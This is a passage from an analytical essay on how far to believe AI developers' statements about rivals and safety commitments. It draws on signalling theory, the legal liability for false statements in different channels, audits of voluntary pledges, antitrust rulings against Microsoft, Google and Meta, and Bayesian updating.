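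CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied-hands signals, but a sender bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it backs down. Those costs can show that the sender cared enough to bear them, though they give it no reason to keep its word afterwards.

Quek also tested how people react to the four mechanisms. He told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, varied the type and size of the cost attached to the threat, and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were small, whereas the other three mechanisms helped only when the cost was large. These were online volunteers judging imaginary countries, so the result may not hold for officials who judge companies, but it suggests that a small deposit could persuade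 them even if a small donation would not.

### The delayed release of Claude

CSET's best-known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a passage that appears in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, CSET wrote that by waiting, Anthropic showed it was willing to stay out of the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It was less impressed by the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

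The delay is weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. The cost a company expected when it made a decision reveals its priorities, and before ChatGPT few people expected a chatbot to earn much. A young company might also have waited because it lacked the staff and chips to serve the public. But hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew in 2022 that Claude existed, so the company probably didn't delay to win praise. A sacrifice made in private is a poor signal at the time, but it can be good evidence later if someone other than the company can confirm the reason for it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

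The 2022 delay also didn't bind Anthropic to anything, so nobody should have read it as a commitment about 2024. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a summary of a post by a critic who says that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and then released frontier ones, beginning with Claude 3 Opus. This account comes from an opponent, and it describes an impression rather than a promise.

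The brief caused a quarrel at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly told her that it was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic (CJR, *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry*, 2023). In an email obtained by the New York Times and quoted by Futurism, he complained that the brief put OpenAI at risk during an FTC investigation and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner later said that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Altman reportedly called his conduct "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, he returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. She has since said that the press overplayed the brief's role in these events, because the board was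 already discussing whether to fire him.

Altman had a point about the weight of a director's words, though. An OpenAI director normally has reason to praise OpenAI, so her praise for Anthropic is more informative than the same praise from Anthropic itself.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a much more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how the company published a 244-page system card, concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and gave access only to selected technology partners. The industry already knew that waiting costs money. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that a new model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. But the decision also advertised the model's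 power and spared Anthropic the blame for any attack a customer might have carried out with it, so a developer that cared only about money might have done the same.

### Signals between developers and between states

Developers also have to convince one another. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that companies and countries will cut corners on safety if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. If so, some of the pressure that developers complain about comes from their own inability to make believable promises. Brundage doubts that voluntary commitments are credible enough. He proposes neutral auditors who would confirm a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, and trial runs modelled on a joint American and Soviet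 experiment in detecting underground nuclear tests. Auditors and whistleblowers fit Spence's condition well, since they make a false claim riskier while adding little to an honest developer's burden.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four mechanisms to a harder problem. If the United States were about to gain overwhelming power from AI, its adversaries might attack first unless it could convince them that it wouldn't use that power to threaten their survival. Sunk and installment costs fail here because an aggressive America would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its adversaries calm, so it would accept the same costs while it waited. Public promises are weak too, since a country that dominates the world has little reason to fear for its reputation.

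Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment. Making the deposit large enough would be hard, because a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who make a sincere promise may be replaced, or may change their minds once they have the power.

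Companies face smaller versions of both problems. A $1 billion deposit would deter an AI developer from a breach worth $500 million but not one worth $10 billion, and the value of a breach can grow quickly in this industry. New shareholders or a new chief executive may not feel bound by the founders' promises.

### What a lie costs in each channel

The same statement deserves more belief when it is made somewhere that lying has worse consequences for the developer. This ranking, for the United States, runs from the places with the mildest consequences to those with the most severe.

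| Channel | What a false statement can cost | How the speaker may escape |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Embarrassment, or a fraud suit if investors relied on it | Investors must prove that the speaker knew or was reckless |
| Blog post | The same, or an FTC case if it deceives consumers | Lawyers have usually removed anything that outsiders could check |
| Voluntary pledge | Loss of trust, and possibly an FTC case | The wording is vague and the company can withdraw it |
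| Testimony to a legislature | Up to five years in prison for knowingly lying to Congress | Prosecutions are rare, and members seldom have the company's documents |
| Securities filing | Damages to investors, in a share offering even for an honest mistake | The statement was vague, an opinion or a forecast |
| Sworn evidence in court | Prison for perjury, and perhaps the loss of the case | The witness claims not to remember |

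How strongly a penalty deters false claims depends on its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Perjury carries the same maximum sentence in Congress as in court, but in court the witness faces opposing lawyers who have read the company's emails. The ranking is only rough, because a precise claim in a blog post can be riskier than a vague one in a filing. For example, the federal law against false statements to the government covered Lehane's letter to the White House, but a claim as vague as "our lead is not wide" would be very hard to prosecute.

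Investors who sue over an interview usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. They have to prove that the statement was false and important, that the speaker knew this or was reckless, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. In 2018, Elon Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law. But when investors sued, a jury cleared Musk in 2023, although the judge had already ruled that the tweet was false.

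Investors can sue much more easily over a false statement if it is in the documents for a public share offering. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over an important falsehood or misleading omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. Their lawyers therefore ask for proof of each factual claim in the draft before the company files, and much of a filing's credibility comes from this checking.

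Several rules weaken this protection. Courts dismiss suits over puffery, which is talk so vague or boastful that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Competition is fierce" almost certainly qualifies. The Supreme Court also held, in its 2015 Omnicare decision, that a company's sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

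In 1995 Congress created a legal protection for forecasts, known as a safe harbour. A listed company generally can't lose a private suit over a forward-looking statement if it labelled the statement as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. If OpenAI were a listed company, it could miss its target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 and probably owe investors nothing, but the safe harbour wouldn't cover a false figure for its capacity in 2025. The safe harbour doesn't stop the SEC from suing and doesn't cover a company's first public offering, although judges apply a similar doctrine to forecasts that come with specific warnings.

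The law also encourages companies to overstate their problems, because investors sue when a company has hidden bad news and hardly ever when it has exaggerated its troubles. A developer whose prospectus warns of "intense competition" is therefore taking almost no risk, and the warning may protect it against a later suit. That makes the warning only slightly stronger evidence than the same words in an interview. A statement in the prospectus that the developer has more customers than any rival is much stronger evidence, because investors could sue if it were false.

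### Four questions for any commitment

How much credit a commitment deserves depends on who can verify it, who can revoke it, what the company loses by breaking it, and whether the company would have done the same thing anyway. The next table compares two real commitments with a hypothetical one, in which a developer deposits $1 billion with a neutral party and forfeits the money if it releases a model that failed an outside safety test.

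| Question | Safety pledges to the White House, 2023 | Withholding Mythos, April 2026 | The $1 billion deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it? | Nobody had the job | Anyone can see that the model isn't on general sale, but few can check why | The outside tester |
| Who can revoke it? | The company | The company | Nobody, until the contract ends |
| What does breaking it cost? | Some reputation | Some reputation, and blame for any attack | $1 billion |
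| Would the company have done it anyway? | Often | Quite possibly | Perhaps, if it never meant to release such a model |

A "yes" to the last question matters less for the deposit than for the pledges. A developer that never meant to release an unsafe model loses nothing by making the deposit, while one that did mean to would not make it, so the deposit is a signal of the developer's intentions. When anyone can sign a pledge without giving anything up, a "yes" means that the signature has not changed what the developer does or revealed what it intends.

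It is easy to overlook a company's power to revoke a commitment, because companies publicize their commitments more than their withdrawals. Anthropic was always free to drop its promise to pause, and it did so in February 2026. The same four questions apply to an offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, or to postpone a share offering.

### How far companies kept their pledges to the White House

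The best scorecard on voluntary pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen companies signed up to eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, covering matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one.

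| Company | Share of indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

A zero on an indicator means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise without publicizing it. This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero, but companies have a good reason not to publish the details of their security. Silence is harder to excuse on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. The average for that commitment was 34.4 percent, and eight companies scored zero.

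The scores also involve judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76 percent of them, partly because the promises were vague. They gave a company the point for taking a helpful step even if it was also doing something that worked against the promise. Some companies also scored well without doing anything. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images has the highest average score, 92.2 percent, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no models of that kind.

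Wang and colleagues could not tell how much the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the next eight 44.6 percent, but this may only mean that companies already doing what the pledges asked signed sooner. The individual indicators also suggest that companies did what already suited them. All 16 reported what their models can do, which companies selling a product would do anyway, but none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology and its limitations.

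## What companies said about competition under antitrust scrutiny, and what was found

An antitrust suit gives outsiders a rare chance to check a company's claims about its rivals, because the company's opponents can demand its emails and question its executives under oath. A judge then decides how much those rivals constrain the company. Microsoft, Google and Meta have all faced such suits in the United States since 1998, and all three told the court that they had strong competition. Microsoft lost, Meta won, and Google lost on search, though the judge accepted part of what Google said about AI.

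### Microsoft and the threats to Windows

In May 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting the monopoly that its Windows operating system held on personal computers. Microsoft replied that Windows could lose its position at any time. It cited competition from Apple, the free operating system Linux and handheld devices, as well as from Netscape's web browser and Sun Microsystems' Java, which let programs run on any operating system. Like any antitrust defendant, Microsoft had an interest in appearing to have many rivals.

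Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson rejected the claim in November 1999. Windows had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible chips, and would still have had well over 80 percent if he had counted Apple's computers. New systems could not compete effectively because buyers wanted the one with the most programs, and programmers wrote for whichever was most widely used. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers to its own system, OS/2, but ended up with about 2,500 programs, compared with some 70,000 for Windows.

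Microsoft's pricing also counted against it. In a November 1997 study, its staff concluded that charging $89 for an upgrade to Windows 98 would bring in the most revenue. Microsoft chose that price, although Jackson saw no reason to think that $49 would have been unprofitable. He also found that Microsoft had not considered the prices of rival operating systems, which a company that feared its rivals would normally take into account.

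Microsoft's claim that it faced a serious competitive threat was partly true. In a May 1995 memo, Bill Gates, then its chief executive, warned that Netscape's strategy was to "commoditize the underlying operating system". The government used the memo to explain why Microsoft had set out to crush Netscape. Microsoft therefore needed the threat to look serious to argue that it had no monopoly, but minor to counter the government's account of its motive. When a government lawyer asked Gates in a videotaped deposition which rival browsers had concerned him in January 1996, he answered that he didn't know what the lawyer meant by "concerned".

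In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected a monopoly. It overturned Jackson's order to break up the company and his finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers. The judges considered Netscape and Java unproven threats that might one day have weakened Windows, but held that Microsoft had no right to suppress them in the meantime.

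A company can therefore be right that a rival threatens it and still have a monopoly. Some of the threats Microsoft listed did eventually arrive. According to StatCounter, Android, Google's Linux-based system for phones, overtook Windows in 2017 as the most used operating system for going online. That was 18 years after Jackson's findings, too late to help people buying a PC in 1999. When an AI developer says it could lose its lead, listeners should ask how soon that could happen.

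### Google's "one click away"

Google routinely argued that its users could leave whenever they liked. In September 2011, three months after Google confirmed that the FTC was investigating it, executive chairman Eric Schmidt told a Senate subcommittee that on the internet, competition is one click away. The FTC closed its inquiry into Google's search results in January 2013 without suing.

The Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020 over contracts in which Google paid Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these contracts had illegally protected a monopoly. He restated the main figures a year later in his ruling on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). Half of all US searches went through defaults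 covered by the contracts, and another 20 percent went through Google's Chrome browser on devices where users had downloaded it themselves. Google's share of searches had grown from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020, and it was nearly 95 percent on mobile devices.

Nobody disputed that users could switch search engines, but the evidence suggested that most of them don't. Bing handled about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only a small share elsewhere. In Google's favor, many Firefox users switched back to Google after the browser's maker changed the default to Yahoo in 2014, which suggests that people will switch if they dislike the default enough.

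Google's own conduct was harder to reconcile with its claim. It paid $26.3 billion under such contracts in 2021, and defaults would hardly be worth that much if users made a fresh choice of search engine. In 2020 it also concluded from a study that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse.

Mehta accepted at least part of another Google claim, that it competed for advertisers with sites such as Amazon. He found that Google had a monopoly in the text ads that general search engines sell, but not in search advertising as a whole.

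The case also showed that a company can prepare its internal documents for a future lawsuit. Google had trained employees since at least 2011 to avoid writing about "market share" or "dominance", and it had let many internal chats be deleted automatically. Its emails were still revealing, but such training is likely to leave fewer signs of market power in a company's records. AI developers have watched these cases and have reason to train their staff the same way.

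### Google and the arrival of chatbots

By the spring of 2025, when Mehta held hearings on remedies, Google had a better argument because of chatbots. No witness at the first trial had called generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, a near-term threat to search engines, but it was central to the testimony of the first witness in 2025. Google told the court that AI had made search more competitive, and that the AI industry was so competitive that further restrictions would unfairly hold Google back.

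Mehta didn't accept that AI had opened up search to competition. Microsoft had built AI into Bing and thought it had nearly caught up with Google on desktop computers, but as far as Mehta knew, Bing had gained no market share from this. A start-up called Neeva had built a search engine on AI and failed. The Google executive in charge of the Gemini chatbot testified that it was not taking many searches away from Google. Google's AI-written summaries had, if anything, helped Google by raising the number of US searches by 1.5 to 2 percent.

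He accepted that competition among AI companies was intense, based partly on testimony from people with an interest in the answer. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, agreed that the field was very competitive, and a Google executive called it "the most competitive market I've ever worked in".

In the same findings, Mehta noted that OpenAI had calculated its own share of the US market in December 2024 at about 85 percent, with 7 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for Claude. OpenAI's estimate was higher than the 80 percent of the chatbot market that Musk's companies later alleged it had. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, while five other chatbots, including Google's own, received roughly 500 million combined. That gives ChatGPT about 70 percent of the six chatbots' queries.

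The testimony and the market shares are compatible, because "very competitive" fairly described the race to build models but not how people choose a chatbot. Witnesses described developers overtaking one another in model quality, newcomers such as DeepSeek reaching the top ten within months, and investors supplying plenty of money. Meanwhile, most users stayed with ChatGPT.

The hearing also produced testimony that helped Google in court but worried its investors. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. The testimony helped Apple too, which was earning around $20 billion a year from its contract with Google and stood to lose the money if Mehta banned such payments. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 7 percent of its value that day. Google then had reason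 to reassure investors, and it promptly announced that searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because people can search on an iPhone without using Safari.

Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", and it led him to broaden the remedies in one way and limit them in another. He banned exclusive contracts for Gemini as well as for search, so that Google could not extend its dominance to chatbots. But he let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban would have hurt Apple, Firefox's maker and others who receive the money. In a passage quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*, he also pointed to the "hundreds of billions of dollars" flowing into AI products that threaten traditional search, and said he would reconsider a payment ban if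 competition did not recover. Vasant (2025), in *US judge bets AI arms race will displace Google search monopoly*, read the ruling as a bet on hope. AI mattered less to Mehta's refusal to make Google sell Chrome. He thought the government had not shown a strong enough link between Google's illegal contracts and its dominance, some of which Google had earned by having the best search engine.

The government and Google have both appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict reversed, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For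 Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta's claim held up much better. The FTC sued in 2020, arguing that Facebook and Instagram were in a market for keeping up with friends, where their only rivals were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. It had a strong interest in saying so, because counting those two apps would lower its market share to about 30 percent, far below what courts treat as a monopoly.

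In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He relied most on evidence of what people did when an app became costly to use or unavailable.

| What happened | What people did |
|---|---|
| An economist paid people $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram | They cut about two-thirds of their time, and YouTube gained more of it than any other app |
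| India banned TikTok in 2020 | Nine months later, time on Facebook was up over 60% and on Instagram 150%, against roughly 0% and 25% in a comparison group built from other countries |
| Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021 | TikTok gained the most time and YouTube came second; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok went offline in the US for about half a day in January 2025 | Time on Instagram rose by 58% or 72%, depending on the measure, and on Facebook by 10% or 12% |
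| YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7% |

John List, the economist who ran the payment experiment, was working for Meta. He recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phones for four weeks, and then paid a randomly chosen group to cut back for another four. Because many people spend hours on YouTube anyway, he also divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of the person's time beforehand. A ratio above 1 means that people turned to the app especially as a substitute. For those cutting back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube, 1.9 for Snapchat, and not much above 1 for any other app.

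An experiment that a defendant pays for deserves some suspicion, but random assignment left List little room to bias the result, and Meta didn't arrange India's ban or TikTok's shutdown. Boasberg admitted that all this evidence had flaws. The legal question was whether Meta could profitably make its apps slightly worse, whereas a ban or an outage removes an app entirely. But the FTC had no measurements of its own.

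Meta's executives testified that TikTok was a serious rival, as suited the company's case, but Judge Boasberg found Meta's internal documents more persuasive. By 2021 Meta's staff had estimated that people who installed TikTok spent 17 to 26 percent less time on Facebook. Meta also spent about $4 billion in 2024 on Reels, the short videos it launched in response to TikTok, which is more than a company would spend just to influence a court.

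Boasberg also had doubts about the FTC's expert, Scott Hemphill, who had urged the agency to investigate Meta before it hired him. He questioned whether Hemphill had weighed the evidence objectively, but still considered his opinions on their merits. He noted that even with YouTube excluded, by Hemphill's own figures, Meta had only 54 percent of the time people spent on the remaining apps, down from an estimated 58 percent in 2022.

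The ruling was about 2025, when posts from friends took up only 17 percent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram. Boasberg acknowledged that the FTC's narrow market might have existed when the agency sued in 2020, or when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, so the same claim from Meta about its competition could have been false in 2012 and true in 2025.

In August 2026, Meta defended the verdict in the FTC's antitrust case by again pointing to how few posts from friends its users see (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October, the FTC urged the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

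### Microsoft calls OpenAI a competitor

In its annual report, published on 30 July 2024, Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor for the first time, both in AI products and in search and news advertising, NBC New York reported. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, with a reported $13 billion invested, and its exclusive cloud provider. The previous year's report had mentioned OpenAI only as a partner, according to Entrepreneur, but the new one included it in a list of "emerging competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta".

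Officials were examining the partnership at the time. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had begun asking in December 2023 whether Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI, and the FTC had demanded information from both companies in January 2024. Three weeks before the report, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. A suspicious reader would see both that move and the new wording as attempts to make OpenAI look independent.

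The dates also fit the innocent reading. On 25 July, five days before the report, OpenAI announced a prototype search engine, SearchGPT, which would compete with Bing. That explains the mention under search. The mention under AI products could reflect OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for businesses, which competed with Microsoft's own AI assistant. It launched in August 2023, a month after Microsoft's previous annual report, so the 2024 report was the first that could have covered it. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that nothing had changed, and that the two companies had always expected to compete.

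It isn't clear that the wording helped Microsoft with the regulators. If they decided that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, admitting that the two were rivals would make matters worse, because regulators worry most about a company gaining control of a competitor. The Clayton Act also restricts people from serving on the boards of two competing companies, so Microsoft had reason to give up its board seat before using the word "competitor". The claim was true whatever the motive, since customers could choose between the two companies' products, but it didn't establish how hard Microsoft would compete with a company in which it had invested $13 billion.

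Neither authority settled that question. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including this one. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not investigate the partnership as a merger. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, and added that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The rivalry has since become more real. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept about 27 percent of OpenAI and gained the right to develop the most advanced kinds of AI independently.

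### What thousands of annual reports show

Individual cases can't show how reliable companies' statements about competition are in general. Li, Lundholm and Minnis (2013), in *A Measure of Competition Based on 10-K Filings*, tried to find out by counting words such as "competitor" and "compete" in 10-Ks, the annual reports that listed American companies must file with the SEC. They left out phrases such as "less competitive" and divided the count by the report's length. Across 33,492 reports from 1995 to 2009, the average was 0.58 such words per thousand. A quarter of the reports had fewer than 0.23 and another quarter had more than 0.78.

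They then checked the counts against profits. Competition should wear down unusually high returns, because rivals copy whatever is making the money. A company whose return on its operating assets was 10 percentage points above normal lost about 1.9 points of that advantage within a year if it was in the tenth of companies that mentioned competition least, and about 2.8 points if it was in the tenth that mentioned it most. Returns on new investment also shrank about two-thirds faster in the second group. So the mentions of competition were informative, even though much of the language looks like boilerplate.

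Li and colleagues doubt that managers were simply blaming competition for bad results, partly because the counts predicted profits even better when averaged across an industry, which should cancel out individual companies' excuses. The counts were almost unrelated to industry concentration, with a correlation of only about 0.08 in absolute value. Managers seem to know about pressures that market shares don't capture, such as competition from foreign companies or likely newcomers.

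The paper also found weak signs of distortion. The word counts added most to other measures of competition in industries with many existing rivals and little threat of new ones. They added less in industries with few rivals and a high threat of new ones, where managers have the most reason to slant what they write. Frontier AI, with a handful of leading developers and newcomers like DeepSeek, looks much more like the second kind of industry.

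No one seems to check this part of the annual report either. Li and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of letters in which SEC staff questioned companies about their filings, and the review found no comments on the discussion of competition. The wording has also become more uniform over the years, so Miihkinen used only reports from 1996 to 2009 in *Empirical evidence on the consequences of competition-related 10-K language*. Such wording is probably less informative in an AI developer's 2026 prospectus than it was in a 10-K from 2000.

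Companies also choose which rivals to name. Across 24,256 annual reports that named at least one competitor, the larger the named rivals were relative to the company, the less similar their businesses tended to be. Companies seem to flatter themselves by claiming impressive rivals. Being named as a competitor by other companies may be a more informative sign of a company's strength than the rivals it lists. *Competition Links and Stock Returns* (Eisdorfer, Froot and colleagues, 2019) ranked companies by how other companies mentioned them as competitors, using a method like the one Google uses to rank web pages. Buying the shares of the highest-ranked companies and selling those of the lowest would have earned 16 percent a year more than standard models of risk predict. By this logic, Microsoft's decision to name OpenAI is better evidence of OpenAI's strength than anything OpenAI could write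 about itself.

### Accounts under investigation

A company under investigation for monopoly may also want to look less profitable, and accounting rules leave room for this. For example, it can raise its estimate of how much customers will fail to pay, which lowers this year's profit without any cash changing hands. Accountants call such entries accruals, and they call the part that managers can choose discretionary accruals.

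*The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* (Cahan, 1992) studied 48 companies that the Department of Justice or the FTC investigated for monopoly-related offences between 1970 and 1983. The companies' discretionary accruals lowered reported profits in the investigation years compared with other years. This evidence is indirect, because researchers estimate what a company's accruals should have been and treat the rest as the managers' choice. An investigation may also coincide with other changes in the business.

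Microsoft may be an example. In June 2002 it settled with the SEC, which had found that from 1994 to 1998 the company kept between $200 million and $900 million in reserves without proper support, making its reported income inaccurate. Antitrust officials were pursuing Microsoft for most of that time. But the SEC did not allege that antitrust scrutiny was the motive, and companies also build up such reserves to make their profits look steadier to investors.

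Antitrust enforcement can change what companies disclose. Bourveau, She and Zaldokas (2020), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, found that after governments toughened enforcement against cartels, American companies published more detail about their customers, contracts and products. They suggest that companies that could no longer safely collude in private used their public filings to coordinate instead. An AI developer's public remarks about competition may likewise be meant for its rivals as much as for investors.

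### Why the cases make a poor base rate

Three court cases are too few to estimate how often a company's claim to have strong rivals is false, so they give little basis for judging the next company that makes it. Microsoft and Google lost on their main claims and Meta won, so the claim failed in two of the three cases. Even if the three had been drawn at random, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 9 to 99 percent.

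The count also depends on what one treats as a single claim.

| Claim | What the courts made of it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: rivals could soon displace Windows | Rejected |
| Microsoft: Netscape and Java threatened Windows | Accepted, and used against Microsoft |
| Google: users can easily leave | True, but most stay with the default |
| Google: it has strong rivals for search advertising | Accepted in part |
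| Google: AI has made search competitive | Rejected |
| Google: AI companies compete intensely | Accepted |
| Meta: TikTok and YouTube compete with it | Accepted |

The courts rejected outright only two of the seven claims on this list. Someone who divided the same testimony into twenty claims could get a different proportion.

A bigger problem is that officials don't pick cases at random. Suppose 100 companies under investigation all say they face strong competition, and 70 are right. Officials look at the evidence and sue 15 of the 30 that are wrong but only 5 of the 70 that are right. If judges decide every case correctly, the claim fails in 15 of 20 trials, or 75 percent, although only 30 percent of the companies were wrong. Settlements distort the figures further. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the two sides tend to settle when both can see who would win, so the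 disputes that reach a judge are unusually close.

A verdict doesn't necessarily show whether a company's statements about competition were true. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly, and a company can win such a case because the evidence against it is thin. Judge Boasberg went further and wrote that he had "no doubt" that TikTok and YouTube compete with Meta, but he could have ruled for Meta without saying so.

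Another tally is an even worse guide to whether the companies told the truth about their rivals. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the US agencies are "0-3 in their efforts to break up major technology companies", with trials of Amazon and Apple still ahead. Google avoided a breakup of its search and advertising-technology businesses even though judges had found that it held illegal monopolies in both. The tally measures how reluctant judges are to break up companies.

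Finally, these were all large, established companies defending themselves against the charge that they had no real rivals. Their record is relevant to OpenAI's position in its lawsuit with Musk's companies. It is almost irrelevant when a developer tells the White House that China is close behind, or tells investors that nobody is, because no court has had to decide whether such a claim was true.

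## Turning a statement into a change of belief

Court records can't show how far to believe the next developer that talks about its rivals. A listener has to judge the particular statement, and Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, supplies the arithmetic. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

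The likelihood ratio is how probable the statement is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

### One statement from one developer

Suppose a senator wants to know whether a foreign rival is within three months of catching an American developer. From what she has read, she puts the probability at 0.30, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The developer, which wants lighter regulation, then tells her that the rival is indeed that close. She thinks it would say so with probability 0.9 if this were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.64 and the probability to about 0.39. (I.e. a little more worried than before. All the numbers about the senator are invented.)

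Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 situations like this one, the rival is close in 30, and the developer says so in 27 of them. The rival is not close in the other 70, but the developer still says it is in 42 of them. The developer therefore makes the statement 69 times and is right 27 times, or 39 percent of the time.

The 0.6 accounts for the developer's self-interest. If the developer would make the claim just as often when it was false as when it was true, the ratio would be 1 and the senator should stay at 0.30. If it would make the claim with probability 0.3 when it was false, she should move to 0.56. She doesn't have to decide whether the developer would be lying or mistaken, because the 0.6 covers both.

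The same method works for a developer's silence and for what it tells other people. Suppose the developer is also about to sell shares, so admitting to investors that a rival is close would hurt it.

| What the developer does | Probability if the rival is close | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | The senator's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the senator that the rival is close | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
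| Has the chance to tell her, but doesn't | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Tells investors that the rival is close | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Says nothing about it to investors | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The developer's admission to investors that a rival is close is a statement against interest. The developer would probably keep quiet even if this were true, but it would hardly ever make it up. The strength of the evidence depends only on how many times more likely the admission is if the rival is close than if it isn't. The developer's silence towards the senator is also stronger evidence than its claim, because she expected the claim whether or not the rival was close.

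Her possible conclusions, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, must average to her starting belief. She expects to hear the claim 69 percent of the time, which would move her to 0.39, and not to hear it 31 percent of the time, which would move her to 0.10. The average is 0.69 × 0.39 + 0.31 × 0.10 = 0.30, which is where she started. So a cynic is inconsistent if he gives the claim no weight but would have taken silence as a sign that the rival was far behind.

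### When several developers agree

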